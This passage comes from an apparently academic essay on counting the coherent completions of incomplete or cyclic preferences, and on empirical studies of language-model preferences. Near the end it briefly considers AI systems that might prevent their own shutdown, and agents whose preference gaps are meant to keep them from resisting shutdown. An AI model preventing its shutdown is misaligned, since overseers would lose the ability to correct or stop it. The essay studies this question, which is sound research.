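Researchers who rank sports teams have combined some of these quantities into a single index. Paul Anderson, Timothy Chartier and Amy Langville introduced rankability in 2019 to test whether a set of results supports a meaningful ranking before anyone computes one. Anderson, Pedings-Behling and colleagues (2019), in *IGARDS Technical Report November, 2019*, summarise their index and extend it to results with margins of victory.

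The index uses two numbers. The first, *k*, is the smallest number of changes that turns the results into a complete ranking, where a change adds a missing result or removes an existing one. Reversing a result therefore counts as two changes. The second, *p*, is the number of rankings that one can reach with *k* changes. The index is

*r* = 1 − *kp* / (*k*ₘₐₓ × *p*ₘₐₓ),

where *k*ₘₐₓ is the number of pairs, *n*(*n* − 1)/2, and *p*ₘₐₓ is *n*!. A score of 1 means that the results already form a ranking, and 0 means that they are no help at all. For a partial order, *k* is the number of gaps and *p* is the number of completions. (One of the report's examples has four teams and a single result. The report gives *p* = 6, but half of the 24 rankings agree with that result, so *p* should be 12.)

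Perfect scores are rare in practice. Anderson and colleagues looked at 24 conferences in college football's top division from 1995 to 2012. Only one conference season, the Mountain West's in 2009, had results that formed a perfect ranking.

When results include margins, a perfect ranking also has to be consistent with their sizes. A team should beat weaker opponents by more, and a given opponent should lose by more to stronger teams. Here *k* is the smallest number of violations of this pattern in any ranking, and *p* is the number of rankings with that many violations. In the eight-team Patriot League, the 2008 season had *k* = 155 and *p* = 6, while the 2005 season had *k* = 92 and *p* = 4. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the 2005 season was much more rankable.

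Almost all the difference between these seasons is in *k*. Eight teams have 40,320 possible rankings, so six and four best rankings are both tiny fractions of the total. The 2008 season was hard to rank because even its best rankings fitted the results badly, and the number of best rankings doesn't measure how well they fit.

Multiplying the two numbers also gives odd results for preferences. GAP has *k* = 6 and *p* = 10, so *r* = 1 − 60/1,200 = 0.95. The agent with a settled favourite and nineteen unranked options scores 0.955, although it has told us almost nothing about the rest of its ranking. Two unranked options score 0, because their only pair is unranked and both possible rankings remain open. As *n* grows, *n*! becomes so large that it is easy to score close to 1.

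Later versions of the index add more measures. *On the Linear Ordering Problem and the Rankability of Data* (2021) measures how much of the data agrees with a best ranking, and gives a way to compute the largest Kendall tau distance between two best rankings without listing them all. *Developing a Ranking Problem Library (RPLIB) from a data-oriented perspective* (2022) reports that an index with *k*, *p* and this distance is correlated with how predictable the games are in the March Madness college basketball tournament. It then adds a fourth measure, which describes where in the order the best rankings disagree. The first three measures can be the same for results that leave the champion in doubt and results that leave only the bottom places open. The last two rows of the table at the start of this section differ in this way.

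Szczecinski and Sukheja object that all these indices use only the best rankings. Their error model gives every comparison the same chance of being right. If that chance were one half, the comparisons would be coin tosses, and a best ranking would still exist but would be meaningless. They estimate the chance from the whole Slater spectrum, not just from the rankings with the fewest contradictions.

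FIVE, the ring of five options from the section on cyclic preferences, shows how far the two approaches can differ. Each of its five best rankings needs three reversals, which count as six changes. Its rankability index is therefore 1 − 30/1,200 = 0.975, higher than GAP's.

If all 120 rankings are equally likely beforehand and each comparison is right with probability *q*, the chance of observing exactly this ring is proportional to *s*³(5 + 10*s*), where *s* = *q*(1 − *q*). This chance increases with *s*, which is largest at *q* = 1/2, so under this model the best explanation of FIVE is that the agent chose at random in every comparison.

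## What is known of the preferences of language models

So far we have taken the agent's comparisons as given. A researcher has to ask a language model for its comparisons, and the model may give a different answer when asked the same question again.

Researchers usually measure a language model's preferences by forced choice. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) describe two states of the world, such as receiving a kayak and a 10% fall in global poverty, and ask the model which it would prefer. The model must answer only "A" or "B". They usually ask each question ten times, with the options in both orders, and record how often the model picks each option.

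They then fit a random-utility model. Such a model gives every option an average utility and adds random noise each time the option comes up, and the agent picks whichever option is higher at that moment. There are two common versions:

- In the Thurstone model the noise follows a bell curve. The chance of choosing *x* over *y* is Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ)/√(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²)), where *μ* is an option's average utility, *σ*² is its variance, and Φ(*z*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is one half, the agent picks *x* 84% of the time.
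- In the Bradley–Terry model each option has a score *θ*, and the chance is 1/(1 + *e* to the power of −(*θ*ₓ − *θ*ᵧ)). A lead of 1 gives 73%.

Fitting means finding the scores that make the recorded answers most likely. Because scores are numbers, they rank all the options whatever the answers were, so the ranking is not evidence that the agent has coherent preferences. A better test is how well the scores predict comparisons that the researchers left out of the fit.

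### What a forced choice hides

Suppose the job-seeker from GAP must answer "A" or "B" every time, and tosses a coin when she has no preference. She always picks the same option from each of the four pairs she ranks, and picks each option half the time in the other six. If every pair comes up equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks the options by total wins, which gives *adbec*. This ranking is one of her ten completions, but the output doesn't show that there are nine others.

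A different agent could give exactly the same answers by holding two complete rankings, *abcde* and *deabc*, and picking one at random for each question. The two rankings disagree on exactly her six gaps. So however many forced choices between pairs we observe, we cannot tell an agent with gaps from one that switches between two coherent rankings.

Mazeika and colleagues found that when GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it always answered "A", whichever option came first. It always chose the money when the amount was $10,000, and the car when it was $1,000. They conclude that "always A" is how the model expresses indifference. In support, they find that averaging over both orders, which turns such answers into an even split, makes the fitted utilities more accurate.

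Averaging would help in the same way whether the model was indifferent or had a gap in its preferences. The small-improvement test could tell these apart. If GPT-4o is indifferent between $3,000 and the car, it should prefer $3,100 to the car. If it still answers "A" in both orders, it has no preference over a range of amounts. The jumps to $1,000 and $10,000 are too large to settle this.

Adding a third answer may not be enough to reveal gaps in a model's preferences. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), two models received a description of someone's preferences that left two bundles incomparable. They almost never gave the correct answer, "can't decide", though they always answered correctly when the preferences settled a matched question. The models were reasoning about someone else's preferences, but a model that overlooks gaps in a written description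 might also overlook gaps in its own preferences.

Buchanan and Foster (2026) use "completeness" in a different sense in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, which tested twelve models on choices between investment portfolios. Their completeness index is the probability that a model names one of the options on the menu, so a model that chose from the menu at random would get the maximum score.

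### Larger models give more coherent answers

Mazeika and colleagues compared 500 outcomes in 23 models, all from 2024 or earlier. They used the average confidence with which a model favours one option of a pair as a proxy for completeness. Larger models were more decisive, and more consistent when the wording changed. By this measure the coin-tossing job-seeker would score 70%, from four pairs at 100% and six at 50%. If she always named the law post where she had no preference, she would score 100% without having gained any preferences. Mazeika and colleagues say that the extra decisiveness could come from arbitrary arrangements.

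Their other results make it unlikely that the models' preferences are purely arbitrary. In randomly drawn triples of outcomes, the largest models had cyclic preferences less than 1% of the time, compared with an average of 25% for an agent that tossed a coin for every pair. The fitted utilities also predicted larger models' choices better, and larger models valued lotteries closer to their expected utility. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. This is far above chance, but the fitted utilities still leave many choices unexplained.

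### What a cycle rate can and cannot tell

A cycle rate is easy to compute when the agent has compared every pair. In any three options without a cycle, exactly one beats the other two. If option *i* beats *s*ᵢ others, it beats both other options in *s*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ − 1)/2 triples. The number of cycles is the total number of triples minus the sum of these counts. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) takes this formula and the one for the largest possible number of cycles from Kendall and Smith. For 50 options, the maximum is 5,200 of 19,600 triples, or 26.5%, and choosing by coin toss comes close to it.

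There can be many Slater orders, the rankings that reverse the fewest comparisons, even when the rate of cyclic triples is low. For example, 50 options could form 16 separate copies of CYCLE, stacked one above another, with the last two options ranked at the bottom. Only 16 of the 19,600 triples are cyclic, or 0.08%. Yet each cycle can be broken in three ways, so there are 3¹⁶ = 43,046,721 Slater orders. They are all very similar, since any two differ on at most two pairs in each copy, or 32 of the 1,225 pairs (2.6%) in total.

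If 50 options are completely ranked except that the last beats the first, each of the 48 options in between forms a cycle with those two. That makes three times as many cyclic triples as before, but the cycles all share only one comparison, the one between the first and last options, and reversing it gives the only Slater order.

Two sets of preferences can have the same rate of cyclic triples but different numbers of Slater orders. In the nested version of CYCLE on nine options, every option beats four others. The same is true of a ring of nine options in which each beats the next four. Both therefore have 30 cyclic triples out of 84, but the nested version has 243 Slater orders and the ring has nine.

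The 500 outcomes in *Utility Engineering* form 20.7 million triples, so a 1% cycle rate would mean 207,000 cyclic triples. A model whose only cycles were 166 separate copies of CYCLE would have a cycle rate below one in 100,000 but about 10⁷⁹ Slater orders. So the finding that large models rarely produce cycles is good evidence that they don't choose at random, but it puts no useful limit on the number of completions.

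A low cycle rate doesn't guarantee a stable ranking. An agent that drew a random ranking before each round of questions would never produce a cycle within a round, but its ranking would change from round to round. Pokharel and colleagues compared three small open models that judged which homeless households or emergency patients should come first. Llama had the fewest cycles on all four data sets. Qwen had the most on three of them, but its rankings changed the least on all four when the researchers repeated the procedure with a new sample of pairs. These are judgments about other people's needs, so the results may not carry over to a model's own preferences.

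### One noisy ranking or several

Random-utility models treat contradictions as noise around a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested that assumption on seven open-weight language models, using four sets of 50 items. Two sets required value judgments about which of two jokes is funnier and which of two people a runaway car should hit. The other two had correct answers, since they compared US cities by population and isotopes by half-life. Each model compared every pair under four wordings and in both orders, with random letters as labels.

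The test uses a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If an agent picks *x* over *y* at least half the time, and *y* over *z* at least half the time, it should pick *x* over *z* at least as often as the larger of those two shares. The researchers measured how far the models fell short of this on average, and compared the result with 1,000 simulated data sets in which one set of scores produced all the answers. In nearly every case, the real shortfall was too large to be explained by a single set of scores. It remained significant when the researchers fixed the wording and order of the questions, so changes in wording and order can't be the whole explanation. In one cycle, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

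This is strong evidence against a single ranking with the same kind of noise on every option, but weaker evidence against other possibilities. The Thurstone model of Mazeika and colleagues can break the condition because it gives each option its own variance. If *x* has a high but erratic utility, while *y* and *z* have steady ones, the agent might pick *x* over *y* 63% of the time and *y* over *z* 99% of the time, but *x* over *z* only 75% of the time. Such a model still can't produce a cycle of majorities like the one with the athlete.

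Gaps in preferences can break the condition too. The coin-tossing job-seeker always picks *a* over *b*, and picks *b* over *d* half the time. Under the condition, she should always pick *a* over *d*, but she does so only half the time. Rejecting a single noisy ranking therefore doesn't show whether a model has several rankings or one incomplete ranking.

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture model. For each question, the agent draws one of up to five rankings, each with its own probability. It then answers either by coin toss or by the Bradley–Terry rule for that ranking. They summarised the result with an effective number of rankings, which equals the actual number when all are equally likely and is lower when a few dominate.

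| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

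\* The fitting procedure converged poorly.

In most cases the mixture predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single ranking did. Pooled human answers to the moral dilemmas gave 2.57. The largest human component, with 59% of the weight, favors sparing children and pregnant women, and another, with 26%, favors sparing doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B's single ranking resembles the first.

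The highest and lowest figures both call for caution. DeepSeek's 4.89 is close to the limit of five, so a mixture with a higher limit might have found more rankings. When Chawla and colleagues tried the method on simulated data, it recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five. Gemma 4 31B has an effective number of 1.00 on moral dilemmas, yet its answers there fail the single-ranking test by a wider margin than those of GPT-OSS 20B, which has 3.86. The mixture does not explain what caused Gemma's contradictions.

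A model whose answers fit several rankings needn't have several sets of values. Cities have only one correct order by population, but OLMo's answers fit nearly five different orders. Denver, the 19th largest US city, comes third in two of DeepSeek's rankings and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to confusion about particular items. The same confusion could affect answers to moral dilemmas, where there is no answer key to reveal it.

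These figures don't measure the number of completions. Two rankings of equal weight can leave ten Kemeny rankings, as in the example of the job-seeker's two motives, and a small change in the weights can reduce that number to one.

### Stated payments

A model could rank options consistently and still have no stable utility scale. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. They gave six models a short description of a person's tastes and asked for the most the person would pay for a given flight, apartment or hotel room. They also asked how much the price of one offer would have to change to make the person indifferent between it and another.

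The dollar values a model gives for individual options should be consistent with its direct comparisons between them. If a model values one room at $500 and another at $400, and both cost $300, then the second offer is $100 worse. When asked how much cheaper the second room would have to be to make the two offers equally good, the model should answer $100. If its answer is $20, no assignment of dollar values fits both answers.

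Each model answered 300 questions 15 times. The researchers divided the questions into nine groups, by type of item and description of the person, and looked for the dollar values that best fitted each group. They could reject the hypothesis of a consistent set of values in all nine groups for five models, and in four groups for Qwen 3.6 27B. The typical remaining error was 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, and 19% to 45% for hotels. Depending on the model, the two kinds of question gave significantly different values in 42% to 88% of direct comparisons. In 2% to 13% of comparisons, the answers to the two kinds clearly favoured opposite offers.

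Most of the failures concern how much better one offer is than another, and only a few concern which is better. The test also assumes that an offer's value is the item's value minus its price, which may not hold for someone on a tight budget. The models were judging on someone else's behalf. Ford and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so people might do no better.

Buchanan and Foster found a similar split in their portfolio task. The models' rankings were almost perfectly transitive, but the strength of a preference could shift when an option moved to another place on the menu or when the researchers added a plainly worse third portfolio. For counting completions, this matters most near a tie, where a small shift can reverse a comparison.

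### Choices that the model has to carry out

In most of these experiments, the model's answer has no consequences. But in *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start on the one they chose. One experiment used 200 questions in ten categories, and another used 180 work tasks from nine sectors of the economy.

The models had similar preferences. Nearly all of them most preferred questions that invite the kind of reflective essay they write when free to write anything. Explaining concepts and troubleshooting came next, while ethical judgments and product recommendations came near the bottom. The median rank correlation between two models was 0.79 for categories of question and 0.53 for sectors, and it fell to 0.63 and 0.46 for individual questions and tasks. More capable models avoided tedious work more strongly. They tended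 to pick the shorter of two lists to alphabetise, but not the shorter of two sets of metaphors to write.

As in *Utility Engineering*, cycles were rarer in more capable models. On the questions, the correlation between capability and cycle rate was −0.67. On the work tasks, the trend may come from position bias. Llama 3.3 70B favoured whichever task was listed first, by odds of 257 to 1, and a bias that strong produces cycles by itself. Without the models with strong position biases, the correlation for work tasks was only −0.25, which could easily be chance.

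The design also limits what one can say about completions. Wang and colleagues divided the 200 questions into 20 blocks, each containing one question from each category, and made comparisons only within blocks. That covers 900 of the 19,900 pairs. Even if a model ranked the questions within every block consistently, its answers would be compatible with 200!/(10!)²⁰, or about 5 × 10²⁴³, rankings of all the questions. The number is so large because the researchers did not compare most pairs, and the model may well have preferences about those too.

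### What a count would need

No published study seems to have counted the completions of a language model's preferences. Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, where they estimated the fewest comparisons a ranking could contradict. They asked for preferences between numbers, between baby names and between fictional cities, with 50 wordings of the question, and decided each pair by a vote across the wordings. The best ranking they found contradicted 17% of the comparisons for numbers, 9% for cities and 7% for names. Their method is approximate, so the true minimum may be lower, and they didn't ask how many rankings achieve it.

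Their results also show that the wording of the question can decide whether a model's preferences contain inconsistencies to repair. When the model was asked which number it would put first, its answers formed an almost perfect ranking, with 0.2% of comparisons contradicted. When it was asked which number it personally fancied, one third of comparisons were contradicted. A count of coherent completions would therefore have to specify the wording or set of wordings it covers.

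Counting the Slater orders would also need answers on every pair. Chawla and colleagues already have these for 50 items, so someone could take the majority answer on each pair and count the orders. The standard recursion would need more than 2⁵⁰ steps, about 10¹⁵, if cycles linked all the items into one group, but far fewer if the items split into groups ranked one above another.

Identifying the majority answer reliably takes many samples. With 400 answers per pair, the standard error is at most 2.5 percentage points, which is barely enough to tell 55% from an even split. Covering all 1,225 pairs of 50 items then takes 490,000 answers. For open-weight models, Buchanan and Foster avoid this repeated sampling by reading the probability of each answer directly from the model's internal scores. This works only when the model answers without reasoning first.

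To count linear extensions, researchers must also decide when a near-even split counts as a gap in the preferences. Suppose 50 items lie on an evenly spaced Bradley–Terry scale, and the model picks the higher of two neighbours 55% of the time and the higher of two items two steps apart about 60% of the time. If 55% is enough for a preference, there is one completion, but a cut-off of 58% leaves neighbours unranked and allows 20,365,011,074 completions. The model's behaviour is the same in both cases, so a single count would be of little use unless the researchers also showed how it changes with the cut-off.

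Finally, the researchers would have to distinguish gaps from ties, for instance by using small sums of money to run the small-improvement test on each near-even pair.

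## Does a large number of completions make a consolidated goal underdetermined?

If a machine's preferences have a trillion completions, it is tempting to infer that nobody could tell from those preferences which goal it will end up with. The goal would then be underdetermined, meaning that the original preferences do not fix it. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. The agent starts with gaps or cycles in its preferences.
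2. It ends up acting on one coherent ranking.
3. Many rankings are compatible with the preferences it started with.
4. Nothing else selects among those rankings.

Therefore nobody can predict the agent's final goal from its starting preferences.

Counting completions supports only the claim that many rankings are compatible with an agent's initial preferences. Whether a consolidated goal is underdetermined also depends on how agents acquire and change their preferences.

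### Are there gaps to begin with?

The small-improvement test makes it plausible that people have gaps in their preferences. The evidence for gaps in language models is weaker, because forced choices cannot distinguish a gap from a tie or from several rankings used in turn. An untested pair in a data set, such as the many that Wang and colleagues left out, isn't evidence of a missing preference either.

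Training can also fill gaps before the finished system makes any choices. Benavoli and colleagues describe how language models are usually fitted to human preferences. Annotators must pick one of two answers, and developers use these choices to train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer. The reward model gives every answer a score, so it ranks all of them, including those between which the annotators had no preference. Benavoli and colleagues prove that when a person must choose between incomparable options, the choices given to the machine will look irrational, since she may choose differently the next time.

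If the annotators answered like the coin-tossing job-seeker in the previous section, the fitted scores would rank the posts *adbec*. The fitting procedure would have picked one of GAP's ten completions, and the reward model would never have had any gaps to consolidate. (A system trained with a reward model doesn't necessarily adopt the same ranking as its own.)

### Do agents complete their preferences?

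AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* lists coherence arguments among the reasons to expect somewhat goal-directed AI systems to become more strongly goal-directed. Wentworth and Lorell's *Why Not Subagents?* gives an unusually concrete argument of this kind about gaps in preferences. In its example, two people share a pizza. John ranks anchovy below both mushroom and pepperoni, and David ranks it above both. John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. They can therefore be left with mushroom even though they could have reached pepperoni, which both prefer, by going through anchovy.

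John and David can do better by signing a contract in advance. Each gives up his veto with some probability, and they set the probabilities so that they have anchovy as often as before. They then have pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, which suits both. In a reader's example from the discussion, offers to replace anchovy with pepperoni arrive three times as often as offers to replace mushroom with anchovy, so John would always give up his veto and David would give up his with probability 1/3. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent has an incentive to fill the gaps in its preferences whenever it prefers one option to another and has no preference between either of them and a third.

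The contract also narrows the result. A preference for pepperoni over mushroom, with anchovy unranked, has three completions, in which anchovy comes first, second or last. But the contract can add only two preferences, anchovy over mushroom and pepperoni over anchovy. If it adds both, anchovy comes second, and if it adds only one, the remaining gap works like a tie. So the contract argument for the second premise also casts some doubt on the fourth, although Wentworth and Lorell leave the outcome to bargaining when there are many interlocking gaps.

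Elliott Thornley, whose work on AI shutdown relies on incomplete preferences, replies in the same discussion that John and David need the contract only because they follow a short-sighted veto rule. He proposes that the agent instead reject a sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good according to all its utility functions and better according to at least one. The agent then chooses arbitrarily among the remaining sequences. If John and David know that they will be able to swap anchovy for pepperoni, they accept the anchovy under this rule, so they never end up with mushroom. If they don't know, they are unaware of having missed anything, so they have no reason to change their preferences.

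A far-sighted designer, or a training process, might instead set the preferences of a short-sighted agent. Thornley accepts that this could lead to complete preferences, but points out that it depends on the trades the agent will face. Suppose an agent has no preference between *A* and *B*. In one situation, choosing *A* means missing a better version of *A*, and in another, choosing *B* means missing a better version of *B*. If the two situations are equally likely, the agent makes the wrong choice half the time whatever it does, so adding a preference doesn't help. If their probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, always choosing *B* reduces the chance of a wrong choice to 0.4. In this second case, the environment both creates the pressure to add a preference and determines which preference is added.

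Wentworth objects that agents seldom know which trades will come up. Thornley answers that an agent can treat an uncertain future trade as a gamble and apply the same rule. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proves a general result of this kind. An agent with preference gaps that follows the paper's rule for choosing among plans never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty.

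Such a rule can still close some gaps. Suppose the job-seeker turns down *a* for *d* and then unexpectedly gets the chance to swap *d* for *b*. Accepting would leave her with *b* when she could have had *a*, so the rule forbids it, and she acts as if she ranked *d* above *b*. But it never closes all of them. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* shows that, under certain assumptions, an agent's choice always stays arbitrary among at least as many options as there are groups of mutually comparable ones. GAP has two such groups, the law posts and the orchestra posts, so the choice between the best of each, *a* and *d*, stays arbitrary.

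Wentworth disagrees that this keeps the preferences incomplete in any useful sense. At the start the agent somehow picks a plan, and from then on it behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan, even if no one knew in advance which plan it would pick.

Both sides accept that the starting preferences don't determine the choice between *a* and *d*. They disagree about whether the job-seeker has a consolidated goal after she chooses. If she would stick to her choice in later decisions, she has one, though nobody could have predicted it from GAP. If she might choose differently the next time, no single ranking describes her, so there is no consolidated goal to be underdetermined.

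Designers may also want to keep the gaps. Thornley hopes to use them to build AI systems that don't resist being shut down, and Benavoli and colleagues argue that an AI assistant must be able to represent incomplete preferences to be safe. But Thornley concedes that an agent with gaps may be indifferent to having them filled. It would then have no reason of its own to prevent consolidation.

### Does an agent have a reason to break a circle?

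When an agent with CYCLE pays to trade its way around the circle, an outsider sees a loss, but by the agent's own preferences every trade was an improvement. If the loss is a reason to give up one of the three comparisons, the improvements seem to be equally good reasons to keep all three.

Something similar happens when an agent is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. It can sell an apple for $1, buy one back for $2, and repeat this until its money is gone, without ever making a trade it regards as bad. If it values everything else in dollars, its preferences imply that many very different outcomes are equally good. It could then approve a change that made its preferences even less coherent as readily as one that made them more coherent.

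So the pressure to become coherent probably has to come from outside the agent's preferences. A commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* makes this point, suggesting that advanced agents would avoid going around in circles because some selection process had penalised the losses. Such a process would remove only the cycles that led to losses in the agent's environment. It also wouldn't need to favour a particular repair, because reversing any one of the three comparisons in CYCLE would stop the losses.

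### Must an agent keep most of its comparisons?

Every count of completions assumes that the agent keeps as many of its comparisons as it can. Wentworth and Lorell's contract only adds preferences, so it meets this condition, but other processes may not.

*Too many cooks* (Horne 2022) examines the assumption for people. It discusses idealising subjectivism, the view that what is good for you, or what you have reason to do, depends on what you would want if you were fully informed and reasoned perfectly. Horne argues that we need a separate justification for thinking this ideal self would keep as many of your present desires as possible, because the loss of one desire might be outweighed by much greater satisfaction of others. For example, an environmentalist who values her health might reasonably choose a career in green-technology investment that damages it, if the career also brought richer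 experiences and did far more for the environment.

Even a rule of keeping as much as possible of a person's actual desires might not single out one ideal self. Horne asks whether we should measure what is kept by the number, strength or duration of the desires, and doubts that any of these measures would always give a unique result. The rule also gives special authority to the actual self, whose mistakes were the reason for idealising.

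If an agent can lose comparisons, the number of completions understates how many goals it could end up with. GAP ranks four pairs of posts. Of the 120 rankings of the five posts, 10 agree with all four comparisons, 30 contradict one, 40 contradict two, 30 contradict three and 10 contradict all four. If the job-seeker might lose one comparison, she could end up with any of 40 rankings instead of 10. The number of possible favourites also rises from two to four, because *b* and *e* can now come first.

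An agent might also rely on fewer of its comparisons. *Confidence in preferences* (2019) develops a theory in which more important decisions require more confidence in the preferences behind them. Few decisions are as important as choosing a permanent goal. Suppose the job-seeker is sure of all her preferences except *b* over *c*. She could use all of them to choose a temporary job, but if she set aside *b* over *c* when settling her final ranking, she would have 20 completions instead of 10. The theory also lets her put off a decision when she isn't confident enough, so she might not settle on a ranking at all.

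### Fair coins don't make the completions equally likely

Suppose again that an agent prefers *a* to *b* and has no preference involving *c*, so its completions are *abc*, *acb* and *cab*. The agent picks an unranked pair at random, tosses a fair coin to rank it, adds whatever follows by transitivity, and repeats until every pair is ranked.

If it starts with *a* and *c*, and *c* wins, then *c* is also above *b*, so the ranking is *cab*. If *a* wins, a second toss decides between *abc* and *acb*. So *cab* has probability 1/2 and the other two have 1/4 each. If the agent starts with *b* and *c*, then *abc* has probability 1/2 instead, because it follows at once if *b* wins. Averaging the two cases gives the probabilities in the top row:

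| Pair settled first | *abc* | *acb* | *cab* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked at random | 3/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| *a* and *c* | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| *b* and *c* | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

No row gives each ranking a probability of 1/3. The ranking *acb* always needs two tosses, while one toss can be enough for either of the others.

The differences are larger in GAP. With pairs picked at random, *abcde* and *deabc* each have about a 20% probability, because a single toss can produce either of them. The least likely completion is *adbec*, at 4.3%. Yet a reward model would always learn this ranking from annotators who have the same preferences and also toss fair coins.

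The order of the questions can matter just as much. Suppose the job-seeker compares *d* with *c*, then with *b*, then with *a*, tossing a coin each time and stopping as soon as *d* loses. If *d* loses to any of them, it must rank below *a*, so *a* is her favourite with probability 7/8. Suppose instead that she compares *a* with *e* and then, if *a* wins, with *d*. Then *a* has to win both tosses, so the probability is only 1/4.

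Real agents may not use coins to consolidate their preferences, but their experiences also come in some order. A year in a law firm could settle some of the job-seeker's preferences differently than a year in an orchestra would, and those preferences would then constrain how the job-seeker fills the remaining gaps. Order also matters for cycles. If an agent goes through the comparisons in CYCLE one at a time and keeps each one unless it would complete the cycle, it always drops the last comparison.

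Some procedures, such as the random swaps used to estimate the number of completions, make all completions equally likely. But there is no obvious reason for an agent to consolidate its preferences that way. The count therefore gives the number of possible results, but the probability of each depends on the process the agent uses.

### What else could select a completion?

As with Kemeny rankings, strength of preference can determine how to break a cycle, or how to fill a gap that comes from two conflicting motives. It helps less with other gaps, where there is no preference to measure.

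Another possible selector is a second-order preference, a preference about which preferences to have. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives such preferences a central role. It proposes that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be. Yudkowsky calls the extent to which this extrapolated wish is unpredictable "spread", and the extent to which it contradicts itself "muddle".

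Yudkowsky points out that the wish to be a better person can reduce spread or increase it. Someone who can't decide between living in Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if they were a nicer person. But someone unsure what kind of person to be may therefore be unsure about many other decisions.

Both effects are possible in GAP. Suppose the job-seeker wants to be committed to a single profession, and so to rank all its posts above all of the other profession's posts. Only *abcde* and *deabc* remain, so the number of completions falls from 10 to 2, but her favourite could still be *a* or *d*, and the two rankings disagree about all six gaps. Suppose instead that she prefers *a* to *b* only because *a* is more prestigious, and she wishes she didn't care about prestige. If she drops that preference and the preference for *a* over *c* that followed from it by transitivity,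 the number of completions rises from 10 to 30.

It isn't obvious that second-order preferences should prevail when they conflict with others. A wish not to care about prestige is itself a preference, and the agent could give it up instead of ceasing to care about prestige. Second-order preferences can also be incomplete or cyclic. The agent's later approval isn't enough to justify the process either, because even brainwashing can leave someone glad to have been brainwashed.

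Horne argues that idealisation leaves a person with too many ideal selves. With full information and no errors in reasoning, the environmentalist could become a marine biologist, an investor or a violent eco-terrorist. Horne considers letting the ideal selves vote on what the environmentalist should do. If we treat each completion of GAP as one self with one vote, *a* beats *d* for first place by six votes to four. Such a vote gives every completion equal weight, which needs its own defence. Horne prefers to let the actual self decide which ideal self to follow. That decision would determine what the person values, so there would be no earlier fact for an observer to discover.

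The post *CEV* (short for "coherent extrapolated volition") argues that it would be better to make people's wishes coherent before extrapolating them, because coherence becomes harder to achieve the further one extrapolates.

CYCLE shows that an agent can lose a sound preference if it breaks a circle before correcting a factual mistake. Suppose its preference for *c* over *a* rests on such a mistake. If the agent learns this first and reverses the preference, the circle disappears and the ranking is *abc*. If it first breaks the circle by reversing a comparison at random, it might reverse *a* over *b*, which gives *bca*. Correcting the mistake about *a* and *c* then gives *bac*, in which the sound preference for *a* over *b* is still reversed. If each comparison is equally likely to be reversed, breaking the circle first leads to *abc*, *bac* or *acb*, with probability 1/3 each.

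For AI systems, shared training could plausibly determine which completion they end up with. If the language models that Wang and colleagues tested had started with no preferences among the categories of question, and each had filled its gaps independently at random, their rankings would not have been as similar as they were. Something the models share, such as similar training data or methods, probably made their rankings alike. The similarity doesn't show that the models ever had gaps, since training may have given them these preferences from the start.

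If training or the environment selects the completion, the starting preferences alone still don't determine the goal, so the conclusion of the four-premise argument is true as stated. But someone who also knows about the training or the environment may be able to predict the goal, so the argument doesn't show that the goal is unpredictable.

### Many possible goals, or many likely ones

A goal can have many completions even if only a few are likely. Suppose an agent has ranked 19 options and must place a new one. It compares the new option with the worst of the 19, then the second worst, and so on, deciding each comparison with a fair coin, until the new option loses or has beaten them all. There are 20 completions, but the new option comes last with probability 1/2, second to last with probability 1/4, and first with probability 1 in 524,288. The missing information is just under two bits,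 about the same as for four equally likely rankings. With a million ranked options there would be a million and one completions, but still only about two bits of missing information. If the agent instead started with the best option and stopped once the new option won, the new option would come first half the time.

It also matters which features of the goal are uncertain. When the job-seeker settles randomly chosen pairs by coin toss, some completions are more than four times as likely as others. But this hardly affects the chance that she will rank *a* first, and so take it when all five posts are available. That chance is 57%, close to the 60% of completions that put *a* first.

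In contrast, the 59,049 coherent completions of ten stacked copies of CYCLE all rank 405 of the 435 pairs the same way. Anyone who doesn't care which of the top three options the agent chooses can treat the goal as settled for most purposes.

An AI system with a trillion completions would be fairly predictable if they differed only in how they ranked equally harmless ways of wording an answer. A system with two completions would be much less predictable if one ranked accepting shutdown above preventing it and the other did the opposite. Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, suggests that working out what sort of goals a system is likely to develop is sometimes more important than formally modelling its decision procedure.

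### What every completion shares

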